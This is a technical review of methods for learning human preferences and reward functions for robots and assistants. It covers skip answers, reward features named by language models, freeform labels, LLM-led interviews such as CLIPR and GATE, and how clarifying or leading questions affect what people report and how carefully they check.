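People can find a question hard for opposite reasons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference, when nothing important separates the options, from conflict, when strong reasons favour each of them. Their model adds up the weighted differences between the options in two ways:

$$r = \sum_i w_i\,|\Delta_i| \qquad\qquad \kappa = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i$$

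Δ is how far option A scores above option B on each feature. The total r counts every difference, whichever option it favours, while in κ opposing differences cancel out. Suppose a driver cares equally about safety and scenery, route A is 0.6 points safer, and route B is 0.6 points more scenic. The driver is torn, with r at 0.6 and κ at 0. If the two routes are identical, both r and κ are 0. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the net difference, so it predicts a 50–50 choice in both cases.

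Filtering out questions about identical routes loses little information. But the question about safety and scenery shows how much scenery the driver would give up for safety. If the driver comments that such choices are too hard, the language model may learn to reject them. The driver will then answer many easy questions in which one route is better in almost every way, and the planner will still lack the information to choose between a safe road and a scenic one.

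MAPLE's experiments could not reveal this problem. The simulated person skipped only when routes were similar on the most important features, so it answered questions about sharp conflicts without difficulty. Real people do hesitate over such questions. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each made three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult.

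Forcing undecided people to answer is not a good solution either. Flanigan and Si simulated people who, when undecided, tossed a coin, chose by the feature they cared about most or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The rules learned from their answers lost 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the available value on average, but 17 to 39 per cent in the worst case. A test that reports only average accuracy could easily miss these larger losses.

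### What a "skip" answer can repair

In MAPLE, a skip affects which questions come next but does not change the weights, which wastes information. In the paper's example, the driver cannot rank two routes because they are "very similar in terms of safety". This comment suggests that safety matters to the driver, but MAPLE stores it only as a note on difficulty.

A skip can be very informative even without a comment. Suppose a driver puts a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on scenery. Each question compares a safer route with a more scenic one, and has a cutoff, the safety weight at which the two routes would be equally good. The driver can answer only when the cutoff is at least 0.15 away from 0.6. If the software discards skips and uses each answer only to tell which side of the cutoff the driver's weight is on, it can't narrow the weight further than between 0.45 and 0.75. But if it takes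 the 0.15 margin into account, a skip at a cutoff of 0.5 shows that the weight is between 0.35 and 0.65, and a skip at 0.7 shows that it is between 0.55 and 0.85. Together the two skips narrow the weight to between 0.55 and 0.65, but a perfect answerability filter would have removed both questions.

Flanigan and Si found a similar effect in a simulation with five features and actively chosen questions. After 100 questions, with moderate levels of indecision, the total error in the weights was 0.014 when the software learned from skips and 0.34 when it discarded them, out of a possible 2. Discarding skips may prevent the software from ever finding the right weights, because the skipped questions are not a random sample. Learning from skips was also more accurate than learning from forced answers that followed the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, which gave an error of 0.16. The software could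 also learn the size of the person's margins along with the weights.

MAPLE could use skips by adding another possible answer to its choice formula. Bıyık and colleagues did this with an "About Equal" button:

$$P(\text{about equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B), \qquad P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference in reward that the person notices, and P(B) has the same form as P(A) with the two trajectories swapped. With δ set to 1, as in the simulations, the person presses the button 46 per cent of the time when the rewards are equal and 10 per cent of the time when they differ by three points. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they had the button.

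This formula still treats a driver who is torn the same as one who doesn't care. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report which they felt barely changed the speed of learning. The distinction could matter more once the robot acts, because a driver who doesn't care will accept either route, while one who is torn may want to choose personally.

The benefits also depend on people using the skip button honestly. Flanigan and Si assume that people report indecision accurately, apart from some noise, and warn that real people may skip to avoid the effort of deciding. The software would then treat those skips as evidence that the person likes the options about equally, and infer the wrong weights.

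A skip button also can't help with questions that the filter never shows. At the rates measured for Gemini-1.5-Pro, the filter would reject 47 per cent of candidates on the route task, and the person could have answered about a quarter of those. The language model learns about difficulty only from questions that reach the person, so nothing corrects these mistakes. One remedy is to show the person a few rejected questions at random, much as an audit of ROVED would check some accepted labels. If one question in ten were a rejected one, a driver who answered 30 questions would see three, which is too few to measure the filter's error rate. But each answer would give the language model an example of a question it was wrong to reject.

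## Reward features named by a language model, and comparisons built from them

MAPLE learns weights for features that a designer has listed, and Language-Guided Preference Learning chooses among gaits described by five fixed numbers. In both, people decided in advance what could matter. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, leave that decision to language models. Their method, Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), also needs no recorded behaviour, because the annotator compares made-up summaries of trajectories. It is meant for tasks where trying out poor behaviour is slow or dangerous. The tests cover pandemic rules, insulin doses and self-driving cars on a highway.

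### From a task description to a list of features

EARS begins with a conversation between two copies of Gemini 3. One plays a stakeholder and the other a facilitator who helps the stakeholder work out what matters. They receive a short task description and the program code that defines what the system can observe. Following a fixed series of prompts, they list the objectives people might hold, drop those that cannot be measured from the observations, and write a Python function for each of the rest. For pandemic rules, the features might include the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the current rules. The prompts specify a "small set" of features but not an exact number.

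The language model also gives each feature a likely minimum and maximum per time step, and another call converts these into totals for a whole trajectory. The pandemic simulation has 192 steps, so a strictness level between 0 and 4 gives a total between 0 and 768. An event that can happen only once, such as a failure, keeps its range of 0 to 1.

### Trajectories that nobody has run

An imagined trajectory is a list of these totals, one per feature, with no individual steps or video. The program draws each total at random from its range, independently of the others, so it produces many combinations that could never happen, such as an epidemic that leaves half the population critically ill throughout.

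Impossible combinations of features can still be useful because features often rise and fall together in recorded behaviour. If governments tighten the rules whenever infections rise, comparisons of real epidemics may not show whether people dislike the infections or the rules. A comparison of two imagined epidemics can hold infections constant and change only the rules.

The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, and the program sets all the others to zero. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect such pairs to be easier to judge, but they did not test this against pairs with more differences. When the two differences favour opposite options, the answer also shows how the annotator trades one feature for the other. For example, if an annotator would accept an extra 0.5 per cent of the population in critical condition to avoid the strictest rules, but not an extra 2 per cent,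 then the most they would accept is between 0.5 and 2 per cent.

Few random pairs fall so close to the exchange rate, so EARS searches for them by looking for disagreement between models, as Christiano and colleagues did. It draws many imagined trajectories and uses an ensemble of ten small neural networks to estimate the probability that the annotator will choose A. It then picks the pair on which these estimates vary most. If "fast" and "careful" were the only two members of the ensemble, the variances for the three questions used earlier to explain information gain would be 0.16, 0 and 0, so EARS would ask the informative question first. EARS retrains the ensemble after each answer and, at the end, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit one weight per feature.

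A second version of EARS assumes the annotator never makes a mistake. It keeps every set of weights that is consistent with all the answers so far. For each pair, it finds the largest and smallest lead that any of these sets would give A. If the lead ranges from −3 to 5, A wins under some sets and loses under others, and the pair scores 8. If it ranges from 1 to 10,000, A wins under all of them and the pair scores zero. However, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct weights.

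### Who answered, and how good the rewards were

No people answered queries in these experiments. In one set of tests, a scripted annotator answered from the true reward. In the other, Gemini 3 answered from a written description of the objectives, with each answer decided by majority vote over three attempts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about trajectories that could not occur.

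They measured how closely the learned reward and the true reward agreed in ranking 500 trajectories from each simulator. A score of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A score of 0.74 means the two rewards order about 87 per cent of trajectory pairs the same way. The researchers did not train policies on the learned rewards because it would have taken too much computation.

The table shows averages over three runs for four of the six rewards they tested. For the two columns that use its judgement, Gemini had a description based on the true reward's code, which was more detailed than most people could write. The scripted annotator gave 2,000 answers, with random errors.

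| True reward | Gemini writes the reward directly | EARS, Gemini answers | EARS, scripted annotator answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: illness, strictness and stability of rules | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Insulin: health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

When the reward was just average speed, Gemini could write it without comparisons. For the health risk of insulin treatment, Gemini did far better by answering many small questions than by writing a formula from the same description. A more ordinary description barely changed the scores, which were 0.85 for answering questions and 0.27 for writing a formula.

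The other two rewards were harder. One traffic reward also gave credit for safe distances between cars. On it, EARS scored 0.20 with the detailed description and close to zero with the ordinary one, while writing the reward directly scored 0.27. One pandemic reward added a penalty for tightening the rules while infections were low. EARS scored 0.73 on it with the scripted annotator but 0.32 when Gemini answered from the detailed description, so Gemini's answers were probably part of the problem.

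The generated features helped. When the researchers drew imagined trajectories from the raw observations instead, scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. The raw observations included many irrelevant measurements, so the program asked about differences that had nothing to do with the objective.

EARS also did at least as well as two methods that learned from real trajectories with the same number of answers. However, those methods used the raw observations, and EARS may have matched them only because it had better features, so the comparison does not show whether imagined trajectories are as informative as real ones.

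The scripted annotator also made the test easier than it looks. The true reward scores real steps, so it cannot be applied to a list of feature totals. The researchers therefore fitted a substitute reward to the generated features, choosing the one that best reproduced the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for the final scores. As a result, the annotator's answers contained information from the test. They also depended only on the listed features, whereas a person comparing the same numbers might consider something not on the list.

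### Features that earlier teaching neglected

While EARS starts with no information about the weights, *Asking Smarter Questions* starts from demonstrations, which usually give better information about some features than others. A person showing a robot arm how to carry a mug might keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. An earlier method by the same researchers uses variance in the demonstrations to detect features that the person neglected. The new system sorts the listed features into three groups and gives each group its own prior.

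| Group | Most likely weight at the start | How strongly the prior holds it there |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate from the demonstrations | As strongly as the demonstrations support |
| Neglected | None; all values are equally likely | Not at all |
| Irrelevant | Zero | In proportion to a language model's votes |

The language model, GPT-5.2, votes ten times on whether each feature matters. If most votes are for "irrelevant", the program centers the feature's weight on zero and sets its precision (one divided by the variance) to the share of "irrelevant" votes times the typical precision of the well-taught weights. For example, if eight of the ten votes are for "irrelevant" and the typical precision is 50, the weight's precision is 40. Its standard deviation is then about 0.16, so later answers can still move it.

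In these tests, the researchers wrote the list of features, eight for each of two simulated scenes, and GPT-5.2 only voted on them. In the user study, the robot received the correct groups, so the language model played no part. The voting prompt also works against unusual preferences, because it refers to what "a typical human" would consider necessary and requires a vote of "irrelevant" in unclear cases. A feature that matters to only a few people would probably start near zero.

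The robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on. To interpret the answer, it uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with an attention value β for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \beta_i w_i \Delta_i}}$$

Here w is the feature's weight and Δ is the difference between A and B on that feature. Without an instruction, every β has the same value. If the robot tells the person to focus on distance from people, it sets β to zero for every other feature. Suppose option A gains two points for staying away from people but loses two for passing close to the laptop. Someone who considers both has a 50 per cent chance of choosing A, while someone who follows the instruction has an 88 per cent chance. If the person can't ignore the laptop, the robot will infer from the hesitation that distance from people matters little.

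In simulation, the new prior raised the learned reward's performance by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with ordinary active learning from the same demonstrations. The largest improvement was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one setting. Wrongly labelling a well-taught feature as neglected made the robot perform worse at first, because the prior discarded what the demonstrations had taught.

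Twelve people then answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions: with the new prior, the instruction, both, or neither. The prior and the instruction each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it most. The instruction also reduced average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, while the prior did not affect it. But the researchers gave the participants the objectives and used a simulated teacher for the flawed demonstrations. The participants did not clearly prefer having the instruction, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves.

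Simulations with one neglected feature supported that participant's comment. The instruction helped at first, but performance later declined. The robot kept learning about that feature without learning how to balance it against the others.

### When the feature that matters is missing

Suppose a person dislikes noise and doesn't care about speed, so their true reward is −2 times the noise. The robot's feature list includes speed but not noise, and in every recorded trajectory each extra unit of speed adds one unit of noise.

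The robot shows the person one motion at speed 2 and another at speed 1. The slower one is quieter and scores two points higher, so the person chooses it 88 per cent of the time. The robot can explain these answers only by giving speed a weight of −2, although the correct weight is zero. With more pairs like this one, the robot becomes more certain of the wrong weight, as the standard error falls from about 0.62 after 25 answers to 0.31 after 100 and 0.15 after 400.

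The error does no harm as long as faster motions are also louder. Then someone fits a quieter motor, and the robot has to choose between two new motions.

| Motion | Speed | Noise | Person's reward | Robot's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and quiet | 2 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| Slow and grinding | 1 | 3 | −6 | −2 |

The person would choose the fast motion 98 per cent of the time, but the robot predicts an 88 per cent chance that they will choose the slow one. Active query selection is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because once the weight on speed seems settled, another question about speed has almost no expected information gain.

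Even if some of the pairs include a quiet, fast motion, the robot may misread the answers. Suppose half the pairs differ in noise as before and the other half differ only in speed. The person chooses the slower motion 88 per cent of the time in the first half and 50 per cent in the second, or about 69 per cent overall. The fitted weight on speed is then about −0.8. The answers seem to come from an inconsistent user who mildly dislikes speed, but the user is as consistent as before.

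If the list of features included noise, imagined trajectories could solve the problem, because EARS could offer "fast and quiet" against "slow and quiet" even if no existing motor is both fast and quiet. If the list leaves noise out, imagined trajectories may be worse than videos, because the person sees only "speed 2" and "speed 1" and has to guess how loud each motion would be. Someone used to noisy robots will choose the slower one.

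### Unexplained behaviour as a clue

A robot can sometimes detect that its list of features is incomplete. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, look for behaviour that the instruction cannot explain. In their example, a robot being taught to throw away a can walks over a shirt on the floor in one demonstration but goes around a drill in another. The instruction mentions neither object, so a language model listing what matters for "throw away the can" would leave both out.

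When two demonstrations differ but the language model's lists of relevant objects for them are the same, the program gives GPT-4 both scenes and prompts it for hidden preferences that could explain the difference, such as "avoid electronics", with a probability for each. If the entropy of these probabilities is below 1.0, the robot accepts the most likely preference. Otherwise, it asks the person to describe the preference in words. For example, the robot would accept a candidate at 90 per cent if two others were at 5 per cent each, but it would ask the person if four candidates were equally likely. GPT-4 then uses this preference to make a new list of relevant objects.

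Peng and colleagues first tested nine simulated scenarios with common preferences, such as avoiding a hot stove, and had GPT-4 guess each hidden preference without asking. Guessing tended to work better than ignoring the preference, but the difference was statistically significant in only four scenarios. They then ran a study with 12 people, using preferences that GPT-4 could not easily guess, such as a favourite food. Robots trained on the participants' own descriptions did better than robots trained on GPT-4's guesses. Participants also found describing a preference much less effort than editing a list of features. A real four-legged Spot robot trained with the method learned to avoid a laptop after demonstrations that included only a drill.

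The method would probably fail in the noise example because it gives GPT-4 the objects in each scene but not how the robot moved. GPT-4 would have only objects with which to explain a preference about motion. If it gave a wrong explanation with high confidence, the entropy would be low, so the robot would not ask a question.

### People name the dimensions themselves

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, have annotators watch two full videos side by side, type in their own dimensions, such as "speed" or "hygiene", and pick the better video on each. A single vision-language model learns to score a trajectory on any named dimension, so annotators don't have to agree on whether to write "fast" or "speed". The robot's policy then receives a target score for every dimension along with its task.

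Annotators chose their own dimensions for moving toast from a tray to a plate. They used 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics. The researchers fixed the dimensions beforehand for setting a table and putting a cube in a bowl. The paper gives conflicting accounts of who chose them for folding shorts.

The table shows how often a real robot arm succeeded in 20 attempts per method and task. The baselines in the middle columns used one overall judgement per pair of videos. "Same labels" means annotators watched many more pairs to produce about as many judgements, except for shorts, where matching the number would have taken too long. The last baseline copied the original demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

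| Task | Freeform preferences | Overall judgement, same pairs | Overall judgement, same labels | Copying successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate the toast | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold the shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Cube in the chosen bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |

Torne and colleagues report an average lead of 38 percentage points over the next best method. The cube task inflates this average because it tests whether a user can direct the robot to a particular bowl, which a single overall score cannot specify. Without that task, the lead is about 33 points. The lead was much smaller on a simulated task of putting away two objects, where the success rate was 84 per cent with freeform preferences and 79 per cent with overall judgements, with standard errors of 9 and 6 points.

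The toast results are the best evidence for letting people name the dimensions. One attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another picks the toast up with the gripper, which is less hygienic. People who judge each dimension separately don't have to combine these faults into one answer, as they would in an overall judgement.

Collecting the labels was about 1.85 times faster per label than collecting overall judgements, because one viewing of two videos produces several labels, but each pair took longer. Annotators gave about 1,477 labels for 295 pairs of toast videos, or about five per pair. If the average speed-up applies to toast, labelling a pair took about 2.7 times as long as making an overall judgement, and all 295 pairs took as long as roughly 800 overall judgements. The researchers did not test a baseline with 800 judgements, but those with 295 and 1,492 reached only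 0 and 10 per cent, so spending equal time on overall judgements would probably not have closed the gap.

None of these studies compares features named by people with features named by a language model on the same task. EARS needed no human time to produce its feature lists or answers, but nobody has tested its rewards with real users or on a robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* needed only ten answers per task because the researchers had already supplied the features and the robot already had demonstrations. Freeform Preference Learning took far more human work, but it had to learn from video how to recognise each dimension, and it improved the performance of real robots.

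An annotator can name speed and smoothness as dimensions, and judge one video faster and the other smoother, without saying how much speed they would give up for smoothness. Torne and colleagues leave this trade-off to whoever sets the target scores, whereas EARS measures it directly with two-feature pairs. The two methods could be combined, with people naming the features and imagined pairs used to measure the trade-offs.

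The robot also has to measure whatever people name. In the noise example, an annotator could add "noise" as a dimension, but the reward model of Torne and colleagues receives only camera images and would have to estimate how loud a motion was from how it looked. It would probably learn to use speed as a substitute for noise, repeating the original mistake. EARS would drop noise from its list unless the observations included sound.

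## Preference questions written in words

The annotators in Freeform Preference Learning had to watch two videos before they could name what mattered to them. A question in words needs no video, and one answer can cover many situations. If someone says they want all their drinks cold, the robot doesn't need a separate comparison for each drink. A language model can write such questions, adapt them to earlier answers and interpret the replies, but its wording can affect what people say.

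### A language model as interviewer

Language models seldom ask questions unless someone prompts them to. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave several models planning problems in which the user had left out some goals. None asked a question until the researchers requested one.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, prompted GPT-4 to interview people and then predict their decisions. They call the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. It was not a robot study. The tasks were recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked each person one kind of question:

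| Kind of question | Example from the article task |
|---|---|
| A made-up case to judge | Would you read this article about yoga and mental health? |
| Yes or no | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? |
| Open-ended | What are your hobbies, and why do you like them? |

The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method. Each participant had five minutes. The participant and GPT-4 then answered the same test questions separately. GPT-4's score was the probability it gave to the participant's answer, so a prediction of "80 per cent yes" scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

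Interviews improved the predictions on all three tasks, although on the email task only the made-up cases gave a statistically significant gain. On every task, yes-or-no questions did better than a paragraph the users wrote themselves, but on the bread task the difference could have been due to chance. For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than having people label existing articles.

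Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. Everyone had the same five minutes, so the study measured how much people could convey in that time, not how much time an interview saves.

Some people also described their preferences wrongly when they wrote them down. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

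### CLIPR: from a conversation to household rules

GATE keeps the transcript of the interview, and the language model rereads it for every decision. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, instead turn the conversation into a short list of rules for a household robot. Their method, CLIPR, starts with 10 or so example requests. Each has several acceptable actions, and the language model does not know which one the user would prefer. It then works as follows:

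1. The model looks for properties on which the actions differ and about which the user has not yet given a view, such as the temperature of a drink.
2. It asks the user about one of them and adds the answer to the conversation.
3. It repeats these steps until it judges that it knows enough or reaches its message limit.
4. It writes a numbered list of rules based on the conversation and the examples.

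The prompt includes the message limit and instructs the model to cover every relevant preference without repeating itself. Because the questions come from the examples, the model is less likely to ask about things the robot will never have to decide, but it may never ask about a preference that the examples do not involve.

In an excerpt from the user study, the model asked whether the user wanted drinks with a meal cold or hot, or whether it depended. The user always wanted them cold. The model then asked about types of cold drink, and the user chose plain or lightly sweet ones, with no caffeine after 2 pm. The user also preferred healthier snacks, with fruit ahead of chips.

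The resulting rules required the robot to serve all drinks cold and to avoid caffeine "after lunch". Unless the user said more about this elsewhere in the conversation, the model had changed the time limit. At 1 pm, the robot might refuse to bring a coffee that the user's answer allowed.

The model can also misapply a correct rule. In one of the paper's worked examples, it is 3 pm, the user avoids caffeine after lunch, and the choices are hot coffee, iced tea and cola. The model picks iced tea and describes it as "non-caffeinated style", although it usually contains caffeine.

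### When CLIPR asks again

After the interview, the user accepts or rejects each of the robot's decisions and names the right action when the robot is wrong. CLIPR groups these decisions into batches and considers asking another question when

$$\mu - a > 1.5\,\sigma$$

Here a is the accuracy of the latest batch, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the accuracies so far. If the first four batches scored 90, 80, 90 and 80 per cent and the fifth scores 50, the mean of all five is 78 and the standard deviation is about 15. The fifth score is 28 points below the mean, which exceeds the limit of 22, so the language model decides whether to look into the failures and question the user.

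This test detects a fall in accuracy but not accuracy that was low from the start. If the rules get half the decisions wrong in every batch, μ − a stays at zero. As printed, the algorithm also includes the latest batch in the mean and standard deviation, so with only three batches, no result can be more than 1.41 standard deviations below the mean. Even a complete failure in the second or third batch would therefore not trigger a question.

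CLIPR adopts new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since the last change. To test this check, Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user contradict its true preferences when answering follow-up questions. Across three benchmarks, CLIPR still accepted 8 of the 33 proposed changes. A wrong rule can pass if it concerns something that has not come up recently, such as what to serve guests.

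The main efficiency claim for CLIPR is that it makes up to 96 per cent fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, which learns from the user's corrections. This figure does not measure human effort. CLIPR still needs a verdict on every decision, which stored labels supplied automatically in the experiments.

### Tests with simulated and real users

Hyk and Saisubramanian used written descriptions of robot tasks, without a physical robot. On the three benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 played a user with a fixed set of preferences. The researchers then tested the method with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. The table shows how often each method chose the preferred action.

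| Test | No information about the user | GATE | CIPHER | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests, simulated user | 50.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% | 83.3% |
| Tidying a house, simulated user | 28.0% | 33.8% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Fetching objects, simulated user | 30.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 67.1% |
| Familiar kitchen situations, real people | – | 69.5% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| New situations, real people | – | 85.3% | 80.5% | 87.3% |

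With real people, CLIPR was clearly better than GATE in familiar situations, but its two-point lead in new ones was not statistically significant. Participants rated CLIPR as less effortful and less frustrating than the other methods.

It is less certain that rules work better than a transcript. When a simulated user answered questions about the same kitchen situations, GATE scored 100 per cent on the familiar ones and CLIPR scored 94.6 per cent. GATE could ask up to 15 questions in that test, so rules may matter less when the conversation is longer.

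### Questions that are informative and easy

In CLIPR, the language model chooses the question. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) instead presents a program that calculates which question to ask when a request such as "bring me a book" fits several objects. A vision-language model lists the objects and describes each one's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations. The program starts by treating every object as equally likely, then picks the property with the highest information gain to ask about.

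Suppose there are four cups. Two are red, one is blue and one is white. Two are large and two are small. A question about colour gives 1.5 bits and one about size gives 1 bit, so the program asks about colour.

When two properties have the same gain, the program picks the one people find easier to remember. To learn which properties those are, the researchers had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's properties by how memorable and useful they were. Text came first for books and drinks, colour for cups, and shape for soft toys. Size came last in every category.

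In a test on 120 scenes, participants answered one question from each of three methods and ranked the questions by how easy they were to answer. A vision-language model then used each answer to identify the object.

| Method | Correct object | Average rank for ease (1 is easiest) |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, ties broken by memorability | 88.5% | 1.36 |
| Model chooses one property | 73.7% | 1.97 |
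| Model asks whatever it likes | 79.4% | 2.67 |

The study did not test a version that used information gain alone, so it cannot show whether the memorability ranking helped. The wording of the questions also differed. For one set of books, the second method produced "Which color book would you like?", while the researchers' method produced a colour question that listed red, orange and white as the choices, which may have made it easier to answer.

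Using ease only to break ties also gives it very little weight. A hard question that provides 1.5 bits is always chosen over an easy one that provides 1.49. As in the work of Bıyık and colleagues, information gain already favours easy questions if the calculation includes how often people answer each kind wrongly. Suppose two objects differ in both colour and size, and people make mistakes about colour 5 per cent of the time and about size 25 per cent of the time. The colour question then provides 0.71 bits and the size question only 0.19, so the program chooses the colour question without a tie-break.

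Another way to ask fewer questions is to infer some answers from others. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, did this for a chatbot with simulated users. The program considered 15 possible preferences and could ask about five, while each user cared about two to four. If a user cares about three of the 15, five random questions will miss all three 26 per cent of the time. The program learned from other users' profiles which preferences tend to go together, and used this to choose questions and predict the answers to those it did not ask. Its responses matched the users' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. But if a user's combination of preferences is unusual, the program could wrongly predict the ones it did not ask about.

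### EgoAsk: what robot-led questions save

In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied whether people find it easier to decide what to teach a robot or to answer its questions. Their system uses smart glasses to share the wearer's view with a household robot. It looks for missing personal information that could affect later help, such as who owns a cup. It scores each possible question from 0 to 2 on both its relevance to what the person is doing and its usefulness. It then multiplies the two scores and asks the question with the highest result, so a question that scores zero on either is never asked.

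Eighteen people each tidied three sets of five objects in a simulated home. In one round they chose what to tell the robot, in another the robot questioned them after they finished, and in another it questioned them as they worked. It could ask up to three questions per object. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher is worse.

| Burden | Person leads | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
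|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload barely changed. Because the robot asked questions, people didn't have to work out what information it still needed, and because it asked during the task, they didn't have to recall the task later. There was only weak evidence that asking during the task was more disruptive. Eleven participants liked questions during the task best, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to lead.

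The questions also brought up information people would not have volunteered. One participant said they would not have mentioned how an object was used or where it was usually kept. The study did not test whether the robot helped people better afterwards.

Hu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a robot that asked questions learned concepts better than one that only listened, but did not significantly reduce teaching time. Both studies suggest that questions can make teaching more effective, or relieve people of one part of it, without reducing the total effort.

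### How questions affect later checking

Answering questions can also make people less careful about what follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and a text-based assistant. They wrote six everyday scenarios, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Each scenario had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a preference the scenario left open. Each part had one clarifying question, making 18 in all.

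Each participant saw three scenarios. Half the participants answered two questions in each scenario before the assistant gave its recommendation, and the other half received a recommendation immediately. One of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

The mistakes never went against the preferences people had just expressed. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether the person wanted to install it themselves. It then recommended an option that matched the person's answer but would take two weeks.

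People who answered questions accepted 52 per cent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 per cent among those asked none. At those rates, questions would have to reduce the number of faulty recommendations by a quarter to keep people from accepting more of them. Those who answered questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations, 76 per cent compared with 61 per cent.

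The increase in accepted mistakes was mostly in the parts the assistant had asked about:

| Response to a faulty recommendation | No questions | Mistake in a part without a question | Mistake in a part with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted everything unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Pointed out the mistake | 38% | 37% | 23% |

There are at least two possible explanations. The exchange may have made that part of the decision seem settled, or people may have looked less closely at its paragraph because it matched their stated preference, while the paragraph for the part they weren't asked about followed a preference the program had picked at random. The study was not designed to separate these effects.

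When asked questions, people felt better understood, were more satisfied, and requested fewer changes for reasons of taste. They also spent about 46 seconds less per scenario reading and evaluating the recommendation, not counting the time spent answering questions. But they probably saved some of that time by checking less carefully, which a study measuring only time and satisfaction would have missed.

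A person who has just answered a robot's questions about breakfast might check its plan less carefully too, but the study did not test robots. Someone watching a robot work may also notice mistakes they would miss in a written plan.

### Leading questions

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of asking questions, but none of the studies above, with or without robots, compared a neutral question with a leading version of it. The closest is a check by Li and colleagues, who compared how people answered each test question after an interview with how others answered after writing a paragraph. They saw no shift. Their comparison could detect a push that moved most people in the same direction, but not one that moved equal numbers towards "yes" and "no".

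One of CLIPR's questions shows how a leading question could arise by accident. It asks whether the user prefers "healthier options", such as fruit and yogurt, or "indulgent treats", such as cookies and chocolate. Some people may choose the healthier options because that answer seems more respectable. The robot might then stop bringing them chocolate based on what they think they should eat rather than what they want.

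The Bradley–Terry formula can show what such a push would do to the learned reward. Let b be the strength of the push towards option A:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B)+b)}}$$

If people have no preference and b is 1, they choose A 73 per cent of the time. Software that ignores the wording will infer that A is one point better.

### Better wording and visible rules

The simplest remedy is neutral wording. EgoAsk prompts the language model not to assume facts the user has not confirmed. The model should ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" rather than why the person uses it only for water. Zheng and colleagues gave every option in their questions both a benefit and a drawback. CLIPR's question about snacks could name the foods without calling them healthy or indulgent.

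Varying the order or wording can cancel a remaining bias. Suppose half the questions push people towards A and half push them equally hard towards B. People with no preference then choose A 73 per cent of the time in the first half and 27 per cent in the second, so the software correctly infers no preference overall. If A is one point better, they choose it 88 and 50 per cent of the time, and the software infers a lead of only 0.8 points. If it also records which wording each person saw, it can estimate the push and recover the full one-point lead. Zheng and colleagues randomised the order of their questions. CLIPR shuffles the possible actions before the language model chooses one, but the paper does not describe shuffling the options in its questions to people.

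Asking an open question first lets people say what matters before the robot suggests an answer. However, open questions can take more thought than yes-or-no questions, and EgoAsk's participants left out things that seemed obvious to them. A robot could therefore begin with one open question and follow it with specific ones. It could also record which preferences the person raised unprompted and which they only agreed to. None of these studies tested whether asking questions in this order gives more accurate answers.

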